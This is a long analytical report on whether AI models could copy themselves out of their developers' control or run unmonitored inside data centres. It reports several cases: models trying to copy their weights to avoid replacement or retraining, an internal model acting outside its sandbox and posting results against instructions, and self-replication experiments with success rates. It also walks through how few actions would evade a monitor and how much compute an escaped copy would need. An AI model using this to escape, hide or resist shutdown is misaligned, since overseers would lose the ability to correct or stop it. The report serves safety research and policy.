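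The vLLM team says operators must choose between fast answers for each user and high total output. Splitting every calculation across a few chips gives fast answers but leaves little working memory for other users. Spreading the model's experts over many chips raises total output, but the network between the chips can slow each answer. The cloud company Hyperstack says Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve Kimi K3 efficiently. A host with eight chips could run the model but would probably pay much more per token.

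One slow copy is enough for any threat that depends more on skill or persistence than on the number of copies. Out of its developer's reach, it could work on a single task for weeks. Some serious harm also takes little computing power. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

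Other threats require thousands of instances: acting against many organisations at once, doing the work of a large company, or keeping up with defenders who have their own AI. Leading developers already operate at this scale and beyond. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for inference to deploy tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. A misaligned AI that left such a company would lose nearly all of that capacity and have only the computing power available at its new host.

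Training a successor takes far more. An AI would need this to grow much more capable from one generation to the next without its developer's help. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives enough detail for an estimate. Its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

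6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

That is about a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and it covers only the main stage of training. AMD lists a peak speed of 10.1 quadrillion four-bit operations per second for the MI355X. At that speed, the eight-chip server that runs Kimi K3 would need nearly four years. Real training runs are slower because they mostly use higher precision and waste a good part of the peak, so a couple of decades is more realistic. The server would also run out of memory, since training must store several other numbers for each weight.

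Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Mistral AI, for example, trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, according to a copy of the model's description on SourceForge, and the finished model runs on eight.

Developing a model takes more computing power than the final training run alone, because researchers first have to find out what works. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the near future, projected how a leading company would divide its computing power once AI did most of its research. The company would use only 5–10% to run the AI researchers, 35% for experiments and 20% to produce training data. If that is roughly right, a copied model with one server could come up with plenty of ideas for a better model but have almost no computing power to test them.

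Improving an existing model can take less computing power than training a new one from scratch. Stanciuc reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successes, raised Mistral Large 4's score on a test of coding agents from 28% to 41%. But this still takes much more computing power than answering requests, because it involves running the model repeatedly on practice tasks and updating its weights.

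### Why the minimum falls, and what shrinking a model costs

The hardware needed for a given level of ability keeps shrinking. Newer chips have more memory. An MI355X has more than twice as much as an H200. Weights have gone from two bytes per parameter to one and then to about half a byte. Working memory per token has fallen even faster. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes a later DeepSeek model, reports that the main part of it takes 890 bytes per token, so a million-token conversation needs less than 1 GB. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much per token, so the same conversation would have needed about 400 GB, if the model could have handled one that long.

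Newer, smaller models also catch up with older, larger ones. Before its final training for particular kinds of task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was about as good as DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the same stage, with a third of the parameters by the company's count. That count leaves out 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory. With those included, the new model is a little under half the size of the old one, still a large reduction within a few months.

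In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a model with 32 billion parameters from LG AI Research scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December.

Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. In Epoch's data, for example, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in 2024, slightly above the 31% of OpenAI's GPT-4 from June 2023, although Epoch lists GPT-4 at more than a hundred times the size. But on LMArena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, GPT-4 was well ahead, with 1,275 points to Phi-3-medium's 1,201.

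The loss from shrinking a model depends on the method. Storing the weights at lower precision rounds them off. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* notes that the model's one-byte version can be more precise than its four-bit version in some situations, and vLLM recommends the four-bit version mainly for contexts below 64,000 tokens. Moonshot and DeepSeek avoid much of this loss by training their models to work with four-bit weights, but that leaves less room to shrink those models further by rounding.

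Having fewer parameters mostly reduces a model's knowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash does about as well as the larger V4 model on reasoning problems if it can reason for longer, but it has less knowledge and falls behind on the hardest agent tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does well on everyday coding and office work but still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

Only rounding could let an existing model fit on a smaller machine and stay more or less the same. A smaller model would have to be trained separately and might not have the same aims. A misaligned AI trying to preserve its aims that way would have to solve a version of the alignment problem its developer faced. The fall in the computing power needed for a given level of ability therefore matters most for later models, which will fit on machines too small for today's models of equal ability.

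### Does a frontier model have nowhere to go?

A sceptic can reasonably argue that a leading model would have nowhere else to run. No ordinary home computer could hold Kimi K3, and even a server with eight H200s is too small for it. Software is another obstacle. The vLLM team had to write new code for Kimi K3's unusual design, and at release its version ran only in ready-made packages because it depended on so much other unfinished software. Getting correct output from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on older AMD chips also took considerable work. The inference software for closed models is usually secret, and without it their weights might be useless on another machine.

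Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reaches the opposite conclusion. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. Under the scheme it considers, they would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and ban training above a certain size. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model got out, Barnett thinks it "very likely" that the model could run on a cluster too small to be monitored. The paper's definition of such a model includes those that could help build a dangerous system or be modified into one.

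For a single copy, the published figures support Barnett. The paper puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte. Kimi K3 is 50% larger but still fits in one server. A closed model could be much bigger without changing this conclusion. Ten trillion parameters, stored as compactly as Kimi K3's, would take up 5.6 terabytes. They would take twelve and a half hours to transfer over a 1-gigabit connection and would fit in three servers like AMD's.

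Companies that don't build frontier models also have suitable chips. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20–30% of the operating total. An H200 calculates at about the same speed as an H100, so the 16 H200s that can run Kimi K3 amount to one part in 750,000 of the lower estimate. Most of these chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres, as Barnett acknowledges, and their owners use them for other work. A copy could fit in many places, but the number of chips doesn't show that it could get into any of them.

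The sceptic's case is much stronger for threats that need thousands of instances or a new training run. Barnett concedes part of this, because some models become more capable when they can compute for longer on each problem. If a dangerous level of ability required a lot of this computing, it might be possible only on large clusters that governments were already monitoring. Barnett also thinks that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. A copy on one server seems less likely to do this if experiments need as much computing power as AI 2027's forecast suggests.

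Whether a cluster counts as unmonitored depends on where governments set the limit, and the scheme in Barnett's paper is only a proposal. A rule covering every group of eight or more chips would apply to Kimi K3 on any of its published set-ups, but not to DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its four old accelerators. A limit based on total memory would be harder to evade by using fewer, larger chips. Either limit would have to keep falling as smaller models improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and warns that this kind of control would probably fail once a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

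## What tests of self-copying have shown

Jan Leike, then leading alignment research at OpenAI, made an early public argument for taking self-copying seriously in a 2023 essay, quoted at length in the LessWrong post *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*. Leike's rule of thumb for the near future was that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Once a copy runs elsewhere, the new host may not cooperate. Leike thought the loss of control would probably be permanent, since backups are easy to make and nobody could be sure of finding them all.

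Leike also distinguished a model's ability to copy itself out from its choice to do so. Developers can test the ability fairly directly. The choice, which depends on the model's alignment or on whether a person tells it to leave, is harder to test.

Self-copying mostly requires ordinary computer skills. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model cannot normally read its own weights. However, an agent with access to the file that contains its weights could copy that file and start a new instance.

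### Testing the steps separately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided self-copying into four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping the copy running. Its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 groups of tasks, which include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy and keep it running.

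The tasks were simplified, and AISI scored each one separately. To copy itself in the real world, a model would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. *SOCK*, another 2025 benchmark, also found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication, including models losing track of the context of their task.

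### Copies inside one cluster

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 model variants as agents on a cluster, a group of computers that share work. Each agent's job was to keep a service available while an automated process repeatedly reduced the number of running instances of that service. The instructions told the agent to take "appropriate measures" and did not mention copying. To succeed, the agent had to start a new, separate service that the process would not affect.

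Most variants detected the problem and began countering it in every run. Six of them also started at least one extra instance every time. But only seven of the 21 ever set up a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, 70%, but this fell to 40% when it used extended reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B added instances in 80% of runs but never set up a separate service, because it kept enlarging the service that the process was cutting. Other agents started far more instances than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 went above three in 90% of runs, but did what the task required in only 40%.

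Liu and colleagues define self-replication as copying the weights, the application code and the software around them to other machines. Some of their results don't meet that definition. The laboratory did not have the weights of closed models such as Claude, so agents running on those models cannot have copied them. They copied the agent program, which would still have sent its requests to the developer's servers. All the copies stayed inside a cluster that the laboratory had let the agents use. The paper is from February 2026, but the models in this test date from mid-2025 or earlier.

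### Breaking in and then copying

Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to the machine it was supposed to copy itself to. The agent ran on a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model and copied itself successfully in 70% of attempts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a later, harder test, in which the agent had to break into the second machine before copying itself there. The paper was published by Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities.

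The agent started on a machine that also held a model's weights. The target machine ran a website with one security flaw that was deliberately easy to exploit. The agent received a single prompt to break in and set up a working copy of the model, and a run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The open-weight models copied themselves. The closed models' weights were on their developers' servers, so those models instead copied the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B, whose files take up about 119 GB.

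| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained administrator access to the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 36 runs.

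Claude got better at self-copying almost entirely because it became better at installing and running a large model on an unfamiliar machine, rather than at hacking. Opus 4 already broke into the target in every run, but it transferred the weights in only eight runs and got a copy working in two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, had almost no trouble with either step. Customers want models that can do this kind of installation for legitimate work, so developers will probably keep improving the skill whatever they think about self-copying.

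Qwen3.6-27B, a small model, and GPT-5.4 each succeeded in a third of their runs. Air and colleagues conclude that the small model already matches GPT-5.4, but the comparison is rough because the setups differed. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to a machine with one chip and split the work between two agents, while a single GPT-5.4 agent had to install a much larger model. GPT-5.4 also had only 36 runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

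The copies could also copy themselves. In laboratory tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% when that copy attacked a second target and 6% at the third. Palisade then rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine. The model copied itself to the second machine, that copy did the same to the third, and the next copy reached the fourth, in 2 hours and 41 minutes and without human help. Air and colleagues report one such chain, which shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would.

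These tests left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The prompt gave the target's address, and the target had no website firewall or intrusion detection. The website also stored the login details for the machine it ran on, which few real websites do. Every target had chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-replication outside a laboratory is probably finding machines that are this powerful, reachable and poorly protected.

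### What has changed since February 2026

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected events. They also could not reliably complete key steps in self-replication, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. To escape control, an AI would need to combine several abilities over a long time, which the systems of the day could not do.

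Bengio and colleagues illustrated their point about replication with RepliBench results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models that were already about a year old or older. They also wrote that the length of task an agent could complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. By May, Air and colleagues were citing an estimated doubling time of about four months.

Palisade's chain combined several of the steps that RepliBench had tested separately. It also avoided the identity checks, because an agent that breaks into a machine does not have to rent one. A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human input. The worm ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over and used them to plan a separate attack on each new target.

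*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises 15 seven-day experiments with a worm that used an AI model, run on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, and some copies were seven generations removed from the original. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended, so it was not simply repeating attacks it had learned. But the researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose and had not tried to make the worm hard to detect.

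In October, researchers at Anthropic reported on self-replication using cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), these tests left out some security steps. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the replication steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their usual rate.

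The February judgement is therefore out of date in one respect. Agents can now spread for a week across a weakly protected network, and they can carry out every step of copying an open-weight model. It is still unknown whether a copy could survive, because nobody in these experiments tried to find and remove the copies.

### Copying a guarded model

In the tests where weights moved, they belonged to open-weight models, which anyone can download without stealing them. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded a new copy from Hugging Face instead of transferring the file it had. Self-exfiltration has little meaning for such a model, because its weights are not confined to a secure place.

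Palisade put the weights on the agent's own machine, but a closed frontier model's sandbox is usually cut off from its weights, so the model would first have to gain access to them. A leading model's weights file may also be far larger (Kimi K3's is about 13 times the size of Qwen3.5-122B's), and the agent would probably have to copy the developer's inference software as well.

RepliBench includes simplified tasks on obtaining weights, but none of these experiments measured whether a frontier model could take its own weights from its developer's systems. Opus 4.6's 81% is the rate at which it installed someone else's model on a badly protected machine.

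AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies as models have become better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it only a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved self-replication from its list of tracked abilities to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

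### Whether a model would try

Palisade told its agents to copy themselves, so its results don't show whether a model would do this for its own reasons. Other experiments have tested whether a model will try to copy itself when given a motive. Willison, in *openai o1 system card*, quotes OpenAI's account of one from December 2024. The company's o1 model found memos, supposedly from its developers, describing it as misaligned and due for replacement. In 2% of cases it tried to copy what it believed were its weights and overwrite the new model.

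Much higher rates are possible under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took the opportunity to exfiltrate its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. AISI's own tests gave models no such motive, and by the end of 2025 it had found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

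This suggests that the inclination depends heavily on the situation, so a low rate in ordinary tests is limited reassurance. Air and colleagues also expect training to change the inclination, because developers are training agents to pursue goals over longer periods, and an agent with a long task does better if it survives and has more resources. That prediction is older than today's models, and AISI's results give it no support so far.

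Models often refused to take part, but not consistently. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time with Palisade's first target, never with the second and 78% of the time with the third. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 10%. Palisade left refusals out of its success rates. Counting them as failures lowers Qwen3.5-122B's rate on the first target from 19% to 7%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. People who download an open-weight model can train it further so that it stops refusing.

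Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure ability and inclination together. Their November study scored 13 models on three factors: misaligned motives, including self-preservation; abilities that could cause harm, such as hacking; and skill at evading monitoring. They multiplied the three scores:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

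Because the factor scores are multiplied, a high score on one cannot make up for a score near zero on another. For example, a model with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.064, the same as a model that scores 0.4 on all three.

Huang and colleagues then ran the models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure if the agent completed a harmful task and another model that checked the record afterwards did not notice. The overall scores correlated with the models' average failure rates at 0.84. For individual scenarios the correlation was weaker, at 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, mainly because of differences in evasion.

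These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers built each scenario from the same elements that went into the score. They also did not test self-copying itself. The comparison of GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro is still useful, because a test of ability alone would have rated the two models about equally risky.

### Would a copy thrive or go stale?

Leike expected a copied model to lose influence over time. To stay ahead, it would have to build better models, which would take a great many chips and world-class skill in machine learning. If it had that skill, its original developer could also use the same model to build better ones, with far more computing power. The copy could try to train itself further, but would then face its own alignment problem. Leike thought it might instead find a niche that earned enough to pay its cloud bills, perhaps through crime.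 It could also sabotage attempts to regulate AI, or be stolen itself. Leike considered these outcomes harmful but not necessarily catastrophic.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Within roughly half a year of an escape, criminals could therefore probably download a model as good at hacking as the escaped copy, and defenders would have better ones.

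But a model that falls behind keeps its abilities, so it could still attack organisations that had not updated their defences. The agent program could also switch to a newer open-weight model, although that model might not have the same aims.

Leike's argument also depends on developers continuing to train stronger models. If governments halted that training, a copy outside their reach would stop falling behind. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *but have the weights left the server* agrees that escaped AIs could not improve faster than those in laboratories, but worries that their existence could make a pause in development impossible.

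In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a different argument, about "rogue replication" by AI agents that acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. A copy that earned or stole more than it cost to run could pay for further copies. The copies could operate in many separate groups, so that finding one group would not lead investigators to the rest. Defenders of this view point out that governments have often failed to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks despite great effort. They need to argue only that people might be unable to get rid of the copies, which does not require the copies to be superhuman, to keep improving or to be able to take over the world.

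Such a population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before someone removes it. This could happen even with a low success rate. At the 6% that Palisade measured for its third target, a copy would need about 17 attempts for each success. Palisade's successful copies took 30 to 60 minutes each. If failed attempts take about as long, a copy would succeed about once every 8 to 17 hours, which is much less than the median of 10 days that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion.

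The calculation assumes plentiful targets, and this is the weakest part of the case for growth. Few servers on the internet have suitable chips. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists ordinary measures that would still stop an AI worm from spreading, such as dividing up networks, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing known flaws. AI developers also have far more chips than any escaped copy is likely to get, and could use them to look for it.

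Zhou and Freeman describe a possible way round the shortage of chips. In their tests, a nine-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. They think small models may soon be able to spread across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. Nobody could shut down all the copies from one place, but their number might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, as long as nobody interfered and there were enough vulnerable devices.

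A small model could therefore run on a great many machines, but it would be no more capable than models anyone can download. A stolen frontier model would be much more capable but could run on far fewer machines. These limits would matter less if copies on machines without good chips could use a model running on a machine that had them, as they could in the worm that Guan and colleagues built. A frontier model on a few servers might act through thousands of ordinary devices in the same way, but it would depend on those servers staying hidden.

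## Running without oversight inside the developer's data centre

A copied model has to find chips elsewhere and stay hidden on them. A model still running in its developer's data centre already has suitable chips around it, and a misaligned AI could try to use them without the checks that normally apply to its work. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called this a "rogue deployment". *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* describes it as a deployment "where the safety measures are absent". The safety measures are those the developer applies to every use of the model, including use by its own staff. One example is checks by a more trusted model.

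### Internal and external forms

A rogue deployment is internal if the model runs in the developer's data centre, and external if it runs on hardware the developer does not control, whether the AI copied itself there or someone stole it. In an external deployment, the new host can retrain the model to remove any safety training it had.

Either an AI or people could start an internal rogue deployment. An agent doing research on a computer that holds its own weights might run an unmonitored copy of itself there. Employees could also run the model unmonitored, whether for personal gain, to win a power struggle within the company, or because they were too lazy to follow the safety steps. Shlegeris also considers hackers who break in but cannot get the weights out. They might run the model inside the data centre and use it remotely, which would give them most of what they wanted from the theft.

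Anthropic treats the two forms as separate dangers. Anthropic (2025) listed "persistent rogue internal deployment" alongside self-exfiltration in its pilot risk report, and kept both in its later report on Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) also included both among the eight risk pathways it considered when reviewing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

### Catastrophes with and without a rogue deployment

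Shlegeris uses "catastrophe" only for an end result that the developer finds unacceptable, such as an AI seizing power or starting a war. An AI's escape from a data centre or a rogue deployment could lead to a catastrophe, but neither is one in itself. In a catastrophe that involves a rogue deployment, something goes wrong while the safety measures are in place that lets the model start running without them, and the unsupervised model then does the harm. In other catastrophes, the safety measures stay in place throughout but fail to reveal or prevent the harm. For example, an AI might lead a government into a foolish war by putting carefully chosen errors into intelligence reports, even with monitors reading every word.

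Shlegeris expects a rogue deployment, in which the AI runs unmonitored, to be attractive to a misaligned AI because starting one is much easier than causing a catastrophe directly. Starting one might take very few actions. People find it extremely hard to amass wealth, weapons or influence on a global scale, and an AI of roughly human ability would need a great many actions to do it, each giving the safety measures another chance to catch it.

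A rough calculation shows the size of the difference. Suppose a monitor notices any one bad action only 1% of the time, and that its chances of noticing are independent. For a plan with n bad actions:

chance of going unnoticed = 0.99ⁿ

A plan that needs 1,000 bad actions would go unnoticed about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that needs five would go unnoticed 95% of the time. These figures assume that each action has an independent chance of being caught, but a monitor that misses one kind of bad action will probably miss it again. Still, a mediocre monitor can protect well against a long plan but very poorly against a short one whose only purpose is to remove the monitor. Shlegeris accepts that a few actions might sometimes be enough to cause a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, and thinks the most plausible case is sabotage of a later model's training.

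A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Shlegeris thinks developers of very capable models should argue two things in theirs: that while the safety measures are in place, the AI will not directly cause a catastrophe, and that no rogue deployment will begin during that time. Companies tend to leave the second to their security staff. Shlegeris wants safety researchers to work on it too, because AI agents that write a company's software may need, for their ordinary work, the kind of access that would let them start a rogue deployment.

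OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration for now, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

### What an AI gains and loses by staying

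| | Internal rogue deployment | External rogue deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a new host | None | Yes, with enough chips and working inference software |
| Computing power available | From a few chip-hours to, at worst, most of a data centre | Whatever the new host has, perhaps a single server |
| Ease of noticing | A small run may pass for ordinary work, but the developer can inspect its own machines | The transfer may be easy to spot; afterwards the developer sees nothing |
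| Ease of ending | Reliable once someone notices, though possibly expensive | Someone has to find every copy and get each host to stop it |

An AI that stays in its data centre doesn't have to move the very large file containing its weights, find chips elsewhere, or get the model working on them. Developers can make escape even harder by capping how much data may leave the building. Shlegeris has a lot of confidence in such simple limits, and mainly for that reason thinks an AI running without oversight inside the data centre might be the bigger problem.

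The drawback for the AI is that the developer knows where the building is. If nobody can work out which chips are running the rogue model, the developer can cut the power to all of them, which would stop it. Managers might hesitate, because this would disrupt every customer and research project that depends on the building.

A developer that knows which job to stop has less disruptive options. OpenAI can halt the output of its research runs within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The company also trains its models in environments without internet access and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This automatic stop is more useful against external escapes. For an internal run, the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the instruction, and noticing the run could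 take far longer.

### From a few chip-hours to most of a data centre

Rogue deployments vary widely in computing power. At the low end, Shlegeris imagines one that gets ten chips for an hour, and thinks it could still take thousands of actions one after another with nobody checking them.

The published speeds for Kimi K3 make thousands of actions an hour believable. vLLM's team measured 118 tokens per second on 16 chips, which is about 425,000 tokens an hour. That is enough for some 2,000 actions of 200 tokens each, if the commands themselves take no time. Many real commands are slow, so "thousands" is probably near the upper limit.

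An AI of human ability will not get very far towards seizing power in two thousand actions, but Shlegeris worries that it would use them to look for a way to set up a longer-lasting deployment. A small unsupervised run therefore matters mainly because of what it could lead to. The harm may be slight if the developer finds the run within the hour and checks what it changed, but stopping it achieves little if it has already led to another. The word "persistent" in Anthropic's phrase suggests that the company is mostly worried about runs that last.

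At the high end, an AI would control most of a data centre without people noticing. Half of a 100,000-chip site would give it 50,000 chips, or 6,250 servers with eight chips each. One such server can hold a model like Kimi K3 and run about six very long tasks at once, so the AI could run about 37,500 instances. It could also use the chips for experiments or to train a successor.

A deployment of 50,000 chips, half the site, would be very hard to hide. Researchers would find half their chips missing, and customers would wait longer for answers. Ten chips are only 0.01% of the site, and their absence could easily be mistaken for normal daily variation in use. So the deployments that are hardest to notice can also do the least, at first. To grow from ten chips to 50,000, an AI would have to escape the developer's notice at every size in between.

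### Why models may have fewer limits inside the company

How easily an AI could start such a run depends on what it can access, and the models with the most access may be ones the public has never used. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined internal deployment, the use of an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. They acknowledge that parts of their account are speculative because outsiders know so little about such deployment.

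One concern is that a company can use a model internally before adding the safeguards that customers get. Researchers also use "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, even harmful ones. Companies have less commercial reason to invest in safeguards when there are no customers to upset, and safeguards often make a model less capable. Some tests also call for fewer safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced its models' safeguards in internal hacking tests to measure the full risk.

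Internal agents may also have wider permissions. An agent working for a customer needs access to the customer's files, while one helping to build the next model may need large numbers of chips, the company's code and its training data. Stix and colleagues warn that, unless somebody sets limits, such an agent could end up with permission to alter its own weights, those of its successor, or the systems meant to oversee both. Engineers normally review AI-written code before the company adopts it, but agents may come to write it faster than people can read it.

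When a public chatbot misbehaves, users complain and journalists write about it, but nobody outside the company would know if an unreleased model did the same. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer, possibly for good, as AI became more valuable for doing AI research.

Most of this was an argument from incentives, with little direct evidence. Developers have since published enough to test some of it.

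### What developers have disclosed since

The prediction about unreleased models has come true at least once. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company intends only for internal use. Mowshowitz's summary also lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. That instance is at least close to a rogue deployment by Shlegeris's definition, even if everyone involved, including the agents, meant well.

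Safeguards have also been switched off by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use disabled the filters and the logging. Anthropic later had a model read every message people had sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. The danger here was misuse by people. But if a wrong setting can remove safeguards from 133 million conversations, a developer can't assume safeguards are in place just because the model is running where it should be.

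Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour alignment review before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concluded that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

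OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It reports that during limited internal use the model acted outside its sandbox and, in one case, posted results on a public website after people had told it to share them only within the company. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows a whole session, whereas earlier checks looked at one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed case was an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' machines for no good reason.

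OpenAI presents this as a success for cautious deployment, and it partly was, since the company found the problem and restored only limited access after fixing it. But it also means that employees were the first to encounter the model's worst behaviour, on a network where an agent could search for other machines. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI has since made internal use a separate stage between research and release, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

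Outside scrutiny has improved more slowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and EU rules, covers internal use only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets round oversight. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators need to know which internal models exist before they can oversee them, but only oversight could force companies to tell them.

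Some companies now voluntarily give outside evaluators access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and they had started work by the time he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

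Amodei has also said that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise "lame" and wants development to stop altogether. The wait helps somewhat against internal rogue deployments, because it delays the work in which agents are most likely to need access to weights. But Mythos Preview's worst behaviour was discovered through use, and two weeks of not using a model for this research will not reveal how the model behaves when doing it.

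### Do protected weights settle the matter?

On a well-designed system, an agent's commands run on one machine and the weights are on another. An AI would apparently have to break into the second machine either to run the weights there or to steal them, so an internal rogue deployment should be no easier than theft.

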